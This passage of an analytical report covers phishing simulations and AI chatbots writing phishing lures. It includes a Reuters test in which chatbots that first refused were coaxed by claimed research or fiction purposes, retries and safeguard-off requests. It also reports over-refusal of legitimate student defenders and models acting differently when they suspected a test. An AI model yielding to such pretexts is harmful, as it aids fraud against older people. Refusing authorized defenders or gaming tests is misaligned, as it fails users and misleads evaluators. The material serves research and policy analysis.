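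A simulation can also measure other defences. The company put a warning banner at the top of the test emails for two thirds of the participants. The click rate was about 10% without a banner and 3.6% with a short one, a far larger difference than training made in either direction. This may overstate the banners' effect, because they appeared only on test emails and some employees may have learned to associate them with tests. Even so, a security department with a limited budget would learn more from this comparison than from another year of click rates. Any organization should also plan for the consequences of a click, since 32% of this company's employees clicked at least once in 15 months, and 56% did at UC San Diego Health in eight months.

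### A holiday bonus and an Ebola alert

In December 2020, GoDaddy, a US company that registers internet domains, sent employees a phishing test offering a fake $650 holiday bonus if they filled in some personal details. About 500 people failed, according to the Arizona news site The Copper Courier. Two days later, the security chief emailed them the result and told them to retake a training course. GoDaddy had laid off or reassigned hundreds of employees earlier that year, and many people found the test cruel. The company apologized to its staff. It said the email had imitated real attacks but conceded that it should have been more sensitive.

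UC Santa Cruz made a worse mistake on Sunday, 18 August 2024, when it sent a simulated phishing email with the subject line "Emergency Notification: Ebola Virus Case on Campus". TechRadar's *The worst security test ever?* reports that the email claimed a staff member had tested positive after returning from South Africa and asked recipients to log in to a page for more details. The page revealed that the email was a test.

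A simulated phishing email about Ebola at UC Santa Cruz caused panic on campus and drew criticism from security experts, according to ITPro's *How not to conduct cyber awareness training*. The same day, the university had to publish a denial, *Phishing email with misleading health information* (2024), which said that there was no Ebola on campus and that the email was meant to prepare people for phishing, including phishing with false health information. University officials apologized that week, according to Lookout Santa Cruz. CyberMaterial reports that Brian Hall, the head of information security, acknowledged that the email had undermined trust in public health messages. In *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity*, Hughey (2024) told the staff he oversaw as a vice provost that the simulation had been based on a real incident, that its topic had caused unnecessary concern and that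 the IT department was reviewing its procedures.

GoDaddy's email mainly hurt the people who believed it and acted on it. They found out that the money they expected wasn't real, and then got extra work because they had responded. The Ebola email could hurt anyone who read the subject line. Recipients who clicked learned within seconds that the story was false, while those who followed standard security advice and left the link alone could go on believing it until they saw the denial. The university also needs people to open and trust its real emergency alerts, and some recipients may now hesitate over the next one.

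Even a test that doesn't play on emotions can cause confusion. The company in the 15-month experiment planned a simulated CEO fraud, in which the attacker poses as a senior executive, usually to request a payment. The company cancelled the email after it caused confusion internally.

### Permission from the employer and consent from the staff

An employer can authorize a test of its own email system and accounts, but this does not mean the recipients have agreed to be deceived. Asking each of them just before the test would defeat its purpose.

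Researchers face the same problem and have rules for it. Lain and colleagues (2024) had an ethics board's permission to run their experiment without informed consent. They argued that asking for consent would defeat the experiment and that going without it would not harm participants' welfare, and they promised a full debriefing and a way to withdraw. Participants had 60 days to withdraw, and 14 did. The small number suggests that few objected strongly, but employees who never read the debriefing probably would not have known they could withdraw.

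The two larger experiments had weaker safeguards. The company in the 15-month study did not seek informed consent or debrief participants, and the researchers did not apply for ethical review because they only analysed anonymous data. At UC San Diego Health, the review board decided that the study was not research on human subjects, for much the same reason. Employees in its control group who clicked saw an error message and were not debriefed. In both cases, the researchers point out that the employer was running simulations anyway. But if a review covers only the data analysis, nobody independent may have judged the deception itself. The two can also be hard to separate, since UC San Diego's announcement says the research team developed the ten email campaigns.

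Organizations that run simulations without researchers usually have no ethics board, so they need other protections:

- **Briefing.** Employees can learn in advance that their employer sometimes sends test emails, as they did in the studies above. A general notice makes an ordinary fake delivery notice fair. It is a poor basis for claiming that anyone agreed to a false report of a deadly disease.
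- **Debriefing.** For a dull lure, a message to all recipients at the end of the campaign is enough. Anything that could worry people needs a correction within hours.
- **Staff councils.** Elected representatives can refuse a test or set conditions, as the personnel council at Braunschweig did. This isn't individual consent, but it gives employees a say that the employer can't overrule quietly.
- **Anonymous results.** Anonymity protects employees who click, but it also stops the organization from sending them to a compulsory course. Since such courses did little for repeat clickers in the Swiss experiment, it probably loses less than security managers fear. UC San Diego Health kept individual results but assured staff that these would not affect their employment.

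Briefing and a council's agreement can make a test more acceptable, and anonymity protects people afterwards, but none of these stops a test email from leaving an employee afraid of Ebola for a Sunday morning. Preventing that requires limiting the themes an organization may use.

### The case for upsetting tests

The best argument for unannounced and emotionally realistic tests is that criminals don't limit themselves to inoffensive lures. Both GoDaddy and UC Santa Cruz said they modelled their emails on real attacks. UC Santa Cruz's *Phishing attacks targeting UCSC employees and students* reported that real phishing had compromised more than 300 accounts. An organization that tests its staff only with inoffensive lures may badly underestimate how likely they are to fall for an email when they are frightened or hoping for money. If it announces the test, they will be more careful than usual.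 On this view, giving employees an unpleasant morning is justified if it helps avoid an attack that could expose medical records or empty a payroll account. Some employees agree. One of the Swiss interviewees was glad to have made the mistake in a test rather than somewhere else.

This is a good argument for difficult tests without advance notice of the date, but a weaker one for frightening tests, because the most successful lures in the studies were mundane. At UC San Diego Health, notices about the vacation policy and the dress code drew clicks from 31% and 28% of recipients, while warnings about a compromised account drew clicks from under 2%. In the study by Tóth and colleagues, a notification from the project management program Jira had the highest success rate, 36%, though only two of the 30 groups received it. A warning that the recipient's data had appeared on the dark web fooled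 nobody. Across all the emails, fear had a very weak relationship with success, and the researchers detected no relationship for appeals to greed or urgency.

Neither study used a false Ebola alert or a promise of a cash bonus, and those lures might have caught more people. But a security team can write a test that catches a third of the staff without making anyone fear for their health or count on money they won't get.

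A sensible limit would exclude any theme that can harm a recipient who believes the email and handles it correctly. That covers disease, death, violence, dismissal and pay, whether an employee, a vendor or an AI model writes the text. Trainers can still teach these themes by showing a clearly labelled example and explaining that criminals use it. If a red team has a strong reason to use one in a live test, it can include only a few people who have agreed in advance to face such tactics.

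The UK's NCSC is sceptical of relying on simulations at all and warns that organizations often overemphasize this kind of training. Answering emails and clicking links is a large part of many jobs, so employees can't always be on guard. They also can't make up for weak technical defences. The NCSC advises employers to make reporting easy and to tell staff openly that phishing is hard to spot. The results of the large experiments fit this advice well.

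Lain and colleagues (2024) suggest replacing surprise tests with drills. Each email would say it was a test and ask the recipient to do something, such as report it. They compare this to fire drills, which also began as surprises and became scheduled exercises. Drills would still remind employees regularly and let them practice reporting, without deceiving anyone. But the researchers did not try the idea, and a drill can't show how many people a real attacker would fool. An organization that needs that number could send an occasional unannounced email about a routine topic such as the vacation policy.

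## The Reuters test of six chatbots

For its September 2025 investigation *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, Reuters (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI to write phishing emails aimed at older Americans. Fred Heiding of Harvard University, who led the 101-person study, then sent some of the emails to volunteers.

### Refusals that didn't last

Grok wrote a phishing email when first asked, adding a warning not to use it in the real world. The other five mostly refused when a request made clear that the aim was to defraud old people. All five complied after mild coaxing or an innocent explanation, such as research into phishing or a novel about scammers. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, at first called the request a scam. When the tester politely asked again, it wrote three fundraising emails for an invented charity, with places to insert links.

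The reporters also asked for fake messages from the US tax authority and large banks. ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Grok and Meta AI refused at first but complied once a reporter mentioned research. The same four gave detailed advice on running a fraud campaign from start to finish.

The answers also varied from one chat to the next. Grok refused one request, then granted it a few minutes later in a new chat. Gemini refused to help a reporter who claimed to be a phishing researcher, but helped another who made a similar claim the same day. Claude and Gemini consistently refused to write emails, supposedly for a novelist, that asked pensioners for their life savings. ChatGPT and Meta AI refused at first but wrote them in new chats. This inconsistency helps anyone who keeps trying. If a chatbot refuses four requests in five at random, someone who tries five times has about a two-in-three chance of succeeding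 at least once.

Reuters doesn't say how many requests its reporters made, so its test shows that refusals can be overcome but not how often. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports a more systematic test of models from the same six companies. Each model received 40 requests: ten that openly asked for phishing, ten that invoked a research institution, ten that gave no context and ten that claimed to switch off the model's safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to comply. Each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with at least one kind of request.

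With only ten requests of each kind, seven successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 40% to 89%. The scoring was also strict. Another model judged the answers and counted any phishing text as a failure, even if it was labeled educational, so an example for a training slide would have failed. One of the requests without context was for a relative's urgent plea for money, which an honest relative might also want help writing.

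### Nine emails and 108 seniors

Heiding and Reuters recruited 108 volunteers through a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. The volunteers were unpaid and agreed to take part in a behavioural study on emails. Harvard's ethics committee had approved the study. The reporters looked through dozens of emails from five of the chatbots and chose the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. They left out Gemini because there were too few volunteers to test a sixth chatbot. Each volunteer received one to three emails, and anyone who clicked on a link saw a page explaining the study.

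Twelve of the 108 people clicked a link, or 11% (95% interval 6% to 18%). Five of the nine emails drew clicks. The trial recorded only that these 12 people had opened a link, though Heiding and Lermen call them "compromised".

| Chatbot | Clicks | Emails sent | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 8 | 91 | 8.8% | 5–16% |
| Grok | 3 | 83 | 3.6% | 1–10% |
| Claude | 1 | 22 | 4.5% | 1–22% |
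| DeepSeek | 0 | 40 | 0% | 0–9% |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 33 | 0% | 0–10% |

These figures add up to 269 emails, one more than the total Heiding and Lermen give. They can't be used to rank the chatbots, and Reuters says the study wasn't designed to compare them. The intervals all overlap. If ChatGPT's emails had the same true click rate as the whole set, 33 of them would still draw no clicks about 22% of the time. The study also used nine texts from five chatbots, so the effect of the chatbot can't be separated from the effect of the topic. One of Meta AI's emails was about a discount programme for seniors, and it might have worked as well if ChatGPT had written it.

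The 11% is the share of people who clicked, and each person received about two and a half emails. The click rate per email was 4.5% (12 of 268). For comparison, Reuters reports that 5.8% of the test emails sent by clients of the security company Proofpoint fooled their employees. That rate is also per email, so it is comparable to the seniors' 4.5%. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the comparison gives no sign that the chatbots' emails were unusually effective.

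The trial also included no emails written by people, so it can't show whether the chatbots were more persuasive than a human scammer. Choosing the best nine emails probably raised the click rate, but the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and got several within a few days, which may have made them more careful.

### How the companies responded

Google said some of Gemini's answers had broken its rules and that it had retrained the chatbot and added safeguards, but it wouldn't describe the changes. Anthropic said using Claude for phishing violates its policy, that users who do so can lose their accounts, and that it had already banned scammers. OpenAI declined to comment on the test results, but a spokesperson said the company relies on several layers of safety, including investigators who look for abuse and cut off the users responsible. Meta called the problem an industry-wide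 challenge and said it continues to test its models. xAI, which makes Grok, and DeepSeek did not respond.

Monitoring accounts for misuse can detect activity that refusals don't prevent. Three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, role-play and answer victims' questions. A scammer can ask for any of these without mentioning phishing or inventing a reason, so stricter refusals of phishing requests would do little to prevent such use.

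### What a stated purpose is worth

Saying that an email is for training costs nothing, and an honest trainer and a fraudster can say it in the same words. The claim is evidence of honesty only if honest users make it more often than fraudsters do:

odds of honesty after the claim = odds before × (share of honest users who make it ÷ share of fraudsters who make it)

Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten people who ask for a phishing email are honest, and that half of the honest people say it is for training. If only one fraudster in ten says the same, the claim raises the odds of honesty from 9:1 to 45:1. If half of the fraudsters say it, the odds stay at 9:1. If all of them do, the odds fall to 4.5:1, so the claim is slight evidence against honesty. If a chatbot is more likely to help people who make the claim, fraudsters have a reason to make it, and it becomes weaker evidence of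 honesty as more of them learn this.

Sometimes a request gives reason to doubt its stated purpose. The emails that Meta AI wrote for a supposed novel had places to insert links, which a novel doesn't need. But a request for a realistic workplace simulation fits its stated purpose, whoever makes it.

Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, told Reuters that a chatbot asked for a phishing email should simply say it can't help. That policy would make false claims useless, but it would also turn away every trainer, including the nine in ten honest users in the example. A security officer usually can't prove in a chat that her campaign is approved, because the model can't call her HR department. Some developers check identity and authorization outside the chat, but most users have never been through such a check.

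### When honest users are refused

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models refuse honest users in another area of security. They analysed 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused or gave evasive answers to 12.2% of them. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

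The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned their authorization and 11.6% of those in which they didn't. When the researchers removed the statement from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%, so the statement itself seems to have caused some of the refusals. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate claims of authorization with attempts to trick them. Part of the difference may also be due to students mentioning authorization mainly when they were asking for something sensitive.

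The paper also reports a 50% refusal rate for requests that contained both a sensitive word and a claim of authorization. The published rates imply there were only about ten such requests, so that figure means little. The models date from 2024, and the students were not asking for phishing emails.

In the Reuters test, chatbots often answered a request they had refused once the reporters stated a purpose. The students' results may have differed because the reporters had usually already been refused, so an explanation could hardly make things worse. Most of the students' requests would have been answered without one, and mentioning authorization may only have drawn attention to the risk. If so, a model can both comply too easily with a fraudster and refuse a defender too readily.

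### Tests of newer models

Companies have since replaced the models that Reuters tested, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on their successors. Related tests suggest that newer models are not always stricter. According to the research group FAR.AI's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people of clearly harmful things, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all such requests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with 35%. In spring 2026, US government investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan hypothetical violent attacks after the chatbots initially refused, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

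*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a more reassuring result for fraud. Models provided little useful help beyond what is on the web unless the user got around their safeguards with advanced techniques. This is compatible with the Reuters result, because a generic phishing email also adds little to what is on the web. Users got more help by splitting a fraud into innocent-looking questions than by stating a criminal aim, so a fraudster may do well enough by giving no purpose.

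The most useful answers in that study came from two open-weight models that someone had modified to remove their safeguards. Even unmodified open-weight models can be very compliant. *GuardPhish* (2026) tested several older ones with 800 phishing requests, and Microsoft's Phi-3 responded to 98.5% of the email requests. About 89% of its responses were ready to use. Some of the models labeled phishing requests accurately when asked to, but still wrote the phishing text.

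The closest recent comparison is a test of marketplace fraud in *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), by Megan Squire of the security company F-Secure. Squire had ten current models play a seller who offers free furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. The instructions didn't use the word "scam" or give a research or fictional purpose. The same model also played the buyer, with one of four levels of caution. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%).

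Five of the six companies in the Reuters test had models in this one. Google did not. Each model played 120 conversations.

| Model | Refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 | 0 |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 55 | 58 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 | 1 |
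| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 104 | 2 | 13 |

Grok refused every time, though its predecessor had written a phishing email for Reuters at the first request. The tasks differ too much to show that Grok has become stricter about phishing. The table also shows that refusal counts can be misleading, since Opus rarely refused but usually protected the buyer by agreeing to payment on delivery. Squire therefore recommends scoring what happens to the victim's money.

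In 472 conversations, the seller's reasoning or messages described the situation as a possible scam, and the buyer still paid in 133 of them. Some of the models' reasoning contained an innocent purpose, which Reuters' reporters had to provide themselves in their test. DeepSeek's reasoning sometimes treated the exchange as role-play and therefore acceptable. In one conversation, Sonnet's reasoning included a claim that it intended to deliver the furniture, which did not exist.

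The 61% is not an estimate of how many people would pay, because Squire wrote the buyers' instructions so that they could be persuaded. A model that is gullible as a buyer also makes itself look more dangerous as a seller. Some models may have behaved better because they suspected a test. Their reasoning showed this suspicion in 90 of the 934 conversations where it was readable. Opus was involved in 38 of those 90, so it might be less careful with a real buyer.

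## OpenAI's rules on phishing and social engineering

In May 2024, OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, a public statement of how it wants its models to behave. In the announcement, OpenAI said that helping a user can conflict with preventing harm, and gave the example of a security company and a scammer who both want phishing emails. It did not explain how a model should respond to either.

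In a similar case about shoplifting, OpenAI said the model should refuse to give tips for getting away with it but should tell a shop owner which methods to look out for. OpenAI acknowledged that a thief could misuse the second answer, but it regarded this as human misuse rather than a fault in the model, and said it could act against the user's account. A trainer who wants a list of warning signs is in the shop owner's position, but one who wants an email to send to staff is asking for more, because a criminal could send the same email.

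### The Model Spec since 2024

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec at least six times, most recently on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI based the newest version on five values, under which a model should follow what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, respect people's agency and show care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists changes from OpenAI's changelog, none of which concerns phishing or fraud. The October 2025 edition's rules on illicit behavior have therefore probably survived in substance, though OpenAI may have reworded them. That edition's sections on illicit behavior, dangerous information and privacy contain no phishing example.

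Under the rule on illicit behavior, OpenAI (2025) wants the model to refuse when users reveal an illicit aim, even if it would give the same information in another context. For instance, the model may calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who merely asks, but not for someone who wants help building one. If the intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should normally assume good intentions and comply. It should never ask users about their intent to decide whether to refuse. That makes sense for phishing, since a fraudster can easily claim to be a trainer.

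A second rule forbids detailed, actionable steps for illicit or harmful activities. If information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts and leave out step-by-step instructions and strategic advice that could increase the harm. This clearly allows an explanation of how invoice fraud works. A finished lure is harder to classify because it contains no instructions but completes one step of the crime. Both rules have the highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies that build products on the model can override them.

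OpenAI relies mostly on systems outside the model to police scams. In a comment on the first rule, it says that its usage policies ban spamming and scamming, but that these violations are hard to address through model behavior because they depend on what people do with the text afterwards.

OpenAI applies these rules in practice by watching accounts. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on their context. In a case study of the same title, OpenAI reports disabling accounts that had drafted persuasive emails in several languages and also asked about antivirus software and network scanning. That combination is much stronger evidence of abuse than a single email would be. OpenAI would have little evidence against a scammer who asks only for one polite payment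 reminder and sends it from another service.

### Translation and messages to individuals

The Model Spec also makes an exception that lets the model translate, paraphrase or correct the grammar of text that users provide, even if the content is restricted. OpenAI argues that this adds little risk, because the user already has the text and other tools can do the same job. The exception does not override the rule on illicit behavior, so the model should still refuse to translate a lure for a self-declared scammer. But a scammer who does not reveal his purpose may get fluent text in a language he does not speak, which is one of the main ways a model can help him.

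OpenAI's clearest rule on messages aimed at one person is that the model must not write content designed to manipulate the political views of a specific individual or demographic group. For example, it should decline to write a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. It should also not tailor political persuasion to users who ask to have their own views changed, since anyone could get around the rule by posing as the target. A phishing email to a finance manager usually has no political aim, so this rule does not cover it, although users who request one could also lie about themselves.

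The privacy rule is more relevant. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants to contact a company's employees about a partnership and asks for their emails, home addresses and financial details. The model should withhold the private information and offer another way to start the conversation. OpenAI marks an answer as a violation if the model sets out to collect the employees' names and contact details. However, the model may reformat an alumni directory that the user uploads. The rule therefore restricts research on a target more than writing from facts the user already has.

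These rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave. According to CNA, the company concedes that current models do not fully follow the newest version. In the Reuters test, ChatGPT wrote emails it had first refused to write.

### What the usage policies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) bind its users and are separate from the Model Spec, which guides the model. The version in force since 20 November 2026 bans deceit, fraud, scams, spam, impersonation and "malicious or abusive cyber activity". It does not contain the word "phishing" or an exemption for simulations.

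Read literally, the ban covers phishing simulations, because they deceive employees and usually impersonate somebody. OpenAI probably does not intend to ban them, since it exempts authorized security testing from its separate policy on cyber abuse. It also grants specific partners case-by-case exceptions to its usage policies, sometimes under written terms, but an ordinary employer is unlikely to have one.

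Other clauses affect how an organization may run a simulation. A phone test that imitates an executive's voice needs that executive's consent if the imitation could pass as genuine. OpenAI forbids evaluating or classifying individuals by their social behavior or personal traits, which could rule out using a model to score employees' gullibility. It also forbids automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review, so an employer may not discipline employees who click a test link based on a model's decision alone.

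The same version has stricter rules on training other models, which matter for the security company in the 2024 example. Customers may not use OpenAI's models to produce training data for models meant as alternatives to OpenAI's own models or services. The company's project is probably still allowed, because a phishing filter is a different kind of product from a general language model. This would be less clear if OpenAI regarded the filter as a competitor to its security products.

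### The Cyber Abuse Policy and its exemption

OpenAI set out its Cyber Abuse Policy in the terms for Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that gives approved security professionals fewer refusals. As of August 2026, the terms list social engineering as cyber abuse, alongside unauthorized access, malware, the theft of logins and data, and several other activities. The list applies the word "unauthorized" to access but not to social engineering, so on the list alone, even a simulation that management has approved could count as abuse.

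OpenAI's policy does not prohibit authorized security testing or benign uses for defense, education, research, privacy protection or incident response. Its examples of permitted uses are malware or vulnerability analysis, responsible disclosure (reporting a flaw to those who can fix it) and red-team planning. These activities must not enable real-world harm, target live systems that the user has no permission to test, or give anyone practical help with abuse.

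An approved simulation fits the exemption well as authorized testing, and a lesson for employees fits it as education. But OpenAI does not mention phishing simulations or awareness training, and it is unclear whether "red-team planning" includes writing the message the team will send. The third condition is the hardest to apply because a realistic lure is ready to send and would give actionable help to a thief who got hold of it. If that possibility broke the condition, the policy would forbid most realistic simulations. It is more sensible to ask whether this user's activity assists abuse, though OpenAI does not say this explicitly.

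OpenAI's help page of late November 2026 defines cyber abuse without the list, as compromising "the integrity, confidentiality, or availability of an information system". The definition includes dual-use activities carried out with malicious intent, without proper authorization or beyond the authorization given. This wording leaves more room for simulations, because a harmless approved test compromises nothing. But it covers some real phishing poorly. An email that persuades a bookkeeper to pay a false invoice may not compromise any computer, so the ban on fraud in the usage policies covers it better.

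### Daybreak's levels and applicants

Trusted Access for Cyber is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products. OpenAI introduced two access levels, Blue and Red, on 7 August 2026, according to its *Changelog*. The table combines the descriptions from two OpenAI help pages of November 2026.

| Level | Who may have it | Intended work | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | Secure software development, code review and general defense | None |
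| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, organizations and governments | Malware analysis, detection of attacks, incident response and checking of patches | Fewer on some models, including GPT-6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organizations | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development and controlled vulnerability research | Fewer on more models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, plus access to specialized cyber models |

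Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. Organizations may have to describe their security work and the tasks they want help with. OpenAI treats false information in an organization's application as a material breach of contract, so lying there is riskier for a fraudster than typing "this is for training" in a prompt. An organization that breaks the terms must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim.

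Approval takes effect only after an administrator or user switches Daybreak on, and some refusals remain even then. It covers only work on systems, accounts, networks or data that the user owns or has explicit permission to test. That list includes employees' mailboxes and logins but not the employees themselves.

Neither help page names phishing simulation or awareness training as an intended use. The closest use they name is red teaming, which suggests Red, but awareness trainers don't usually do red teaming. OpenAI describes the change as reduced "cyber refusals" but does not say whether that includes refusals to write a persuasive email. A security officer could therefore complete the approval process and still be refused a phishing lure.

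OpenAI's additional terms for governments explicitly forbid phishing, along with other uses such as credential theft and sabotage. The list of forbidden uses has no exemption for simulations. The same terms allow authorized defensive work, so an agency could argue that a harmless test is defense and not phishing, but it would be safer to get OpenAI's answer in writing first.

### Companies that sell simulations

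OpenAI excludes Daybreak from customer-facing applications, product traffic and third-party access. A company that sells phishing simulations therefore cannot use Daybreak's reduced refusals in a product that lets customers generate their own lures, nor may it resell or embed the access. OpenAI refers companies with such products to a separate Daybreak Partner Program.

Despite the exclusion, the company can build its product on OpenAI's ordinary models, subject to their usual refusals and the usage policies. In November 2026, OpenAI began requiring approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, but it says a product does not need this approval merely because it uses a model for its features.

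A consultant can be in a better position than a software vendor. A firm hired to test a client's defenses may have its own approved staff use Daybreak on the client's systems with the client's explicit permission. The client gets the test results but no access to the model.

A vendor could also have its own staff write a library of email templates with Daybreak and sell the templates. The customers would never use the model, so this is not obviously a resale of access. But the templates would be part of a product for customers, and OpenAI's ban on "customer-facing workflows" could cover them. The terms do not settle the question, so a vendor whose business depends on the answer should ask OpenAI before building the library.

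### The three levels of request under OpenAI's rules

| Request | Decided in OpenAI's documents | Left to inference |
|---|---|---|
| Generic example | Benign educational use is not cyber abuse. If the intent is unclear, the model should normally comply. | Whether a complete specimen email is still only educational |
| Realistic lure for an authorized simulation | Authorized security testing is not cyber abuse. | Whether testing employees counts as security testing, and whether the bans on deceit and impersonation allow it |
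| Message tailored to an identified person | Users may not profile people's private or sensitive information without authorization from those people. | Whether the employer's permission is enough if the message uses only ordinary facts about work |

In all three cases, the model should refuse a user who admits to planning a theft.

A trainer who asks for a generic phishing example with its warning signs marked is unlikely to break any of these rules. The notes show that the text is meant for teaching, and the example gives a criminal almost nothing that ordinary spam doesn't already contain.

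The most reasonable reading is that OpenAI allows authorized simulations, but permission for a simulation is given outside the conversation, so the insurance company's security officer and a thief could submit the same request for a benefits email. Under the October 2025 rules, the model should probably write the email for both, unless it counts a ready-made lure as actionable help, and OpenAI would have to catch the thief by other means.

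The employer's approval may not be enough for the tailored message. OpenAI's usage policies require authorization from the individuals whose private or sensitive information is involved, and a red team's contract is normally with their employer. A job title or the name of a shared project may not be private, so a message based on them could be acceptable. Details about the finance manager's family or health would be much harder to justify. If the red team also asks the model to find the facts, the privacy rule in the Model Spec applies too. An executive's personal agreement to the test removes most of this difficulty, though the model still has only the user's word that she agreed.

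## Anthropic's rules on phishing and social engineering

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions phishing by name, unlike OpenAI's usage policies. It applies to everyone who uses Anthropic's Claude models, including the customers of companies that build products on Claude. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a legal commentary. Social engineering appears in two sections of the policy, one on fraud and one on computer systems, and only the section on computer systems has an exemption for authorized work.

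### Access to computer systems

Anthropic prohibits users from gaining unauthorized access to systems or accounts "through technical attacks or social engineering". The same section bans creating malware and bypassing security controls without permission. It exempts legal security research, testing and tool development if the user owns or operates the systems, the owner has authorized the work, or the work is part of an authorized program for finding and reporting flaws.

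A workplace simulation hardly conflicts with this section. Clicking a harmless link gives nobody access to anything. If a red team then logs in with a captured password, the owner's permission makes the access authorized. But the exemption begins "This section does not prohibit", so it doesn't apply to the rest of the policy.

### Two readings of the fraud clause

In the section on fraudulent, abusive and predatory practices, Anthropic forbids users to "undertake, facilitate, or generate content for" activities that include scams, phishing, social engineering and malware. Phishing here includes websites and domains that imitate legitimate pages. The section has no exemption for authorized tests.

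On a narrow reading, the clause covers only real fraud. The section's heading is about fraud and abuse, and Anthropic says the whole policy is meant to prevent "real-world harm". An email for an approved simulation is not used to steal anything, so on this reading it would not count as phishing content.

On a broad reading, the clause covers the text whatever its use. A lure written for a simulation can match a thief's word for word, and both imitate a legitimate page in the same way. Anthropic wrote exemptions into other sections, such as those for parody and authorized security research, so their absence here looks deliberate. The section also bans spam and plagiarism, so it isn't limited to fraud in the strict sense.

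The clause's history is compatible with both readings. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) already banned generating content for phishing, and no section of it exempted security work. Anthropic later added exemptions in other sections. It may have just left an old clause alone, but it also revised the policy in autumn 2026 without adding an exemption for simulations.

The best argument for the narrow reading comes from the word "malware", which appears in both sections. The section on computer systems bans malware but allows tool development with the system owner's permission. If the fraud clause banned content for malware regardless of its use, it would cancel that permission. The policy makes more sense if "malware" and "phishing" in the fraud clause both refer to criminal use. The broad reading would also forbid an annotated phishing example on a training slide, which few people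 would call fraudulent.

The narrow reading therefore fits the policy as a whole better, but Anthropic has not confirmed it. The company told Reuters that using Claude for phishing violates its policy, but the subject was fraud against older people, so the statement neither confirms nor rules out that reading. A trainer who relies on it risks losing access, because Anthropic can restrict or close an account merely on suspicion of a violation. Government agencies may have another option, since the company sometimes adapts its restrictions in contracts with them.

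### Impersonation and fake senders

Besides the fraud clause, a simulation could break Anthropic's ban on impersonating real people or organizations, or inventing personas, to mislead an audience about where content comes from. The ban has an exception for "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", but it doesn't help a phishing test, which discloses its nature only afterward. Read literally, the ban covers both a fake delivery notice in a real courier's name and the invented conference organizers in the Braunschweig experiment.

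The autumn revision added a section on deceptive campaigns with similar language. According to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*, Anthropic says it applies to "deceptive activity of any kind (whether political or commercial)". The section bans building or selling tools for "scaled impersonation". Its examples are fake reviews, networks of false accounts and invented news outlets, all meant to pass off somebody's message as independent opinion. A phishing simulation that sends thousands of employees emails from false senders also impersonates on a large scale, though for a different purpose.

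An employer can make a test email less deceptive by sending it in the name of its own HR department, if the department agrees. The email then really does come from the employer, and only its purpose is false. An email in the name of a bank or a software company has a false origin as well as a false purpose.

### Research on a target

A tailored message needs facts about its target, and three of Anthropic's rules bear on collecting them.

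The first rule bans tracking people without their consent, including by monitoring their online activities and associations. It also covers analyzing data that someone has already collected. A red team that searches a finance manager's public posts for a pretext comes close to such tracking. Another rule forbids compiling dossiers on people to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them, but an approved test doesn't have those aims.

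Both rules are in the section on surveillance, which exempts "authorized security research". That exemption is narrower than the one for computer systems, which lists research, testing and tool development separately. A strict reader could conclude that research on how people respond to phishing qualifies but an ordinary red-team test does not. The surveillance section also doesn't specify who has to authorize the work, which matters if a test involves an employee's Instagram account, since the employer owns its mail system but not that account.

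The third rule, in the privacy section, covers profiles built from several sources and shared with third parties without the person's consent. It applies only if the profile serves a use that the policy prohibits elsewhere. Whether a testing firm may give its client such a profile therefore depends partly on the fraud clause. If that clause allows the lure, the privacy rule doesn't prohibit sharing the profile.

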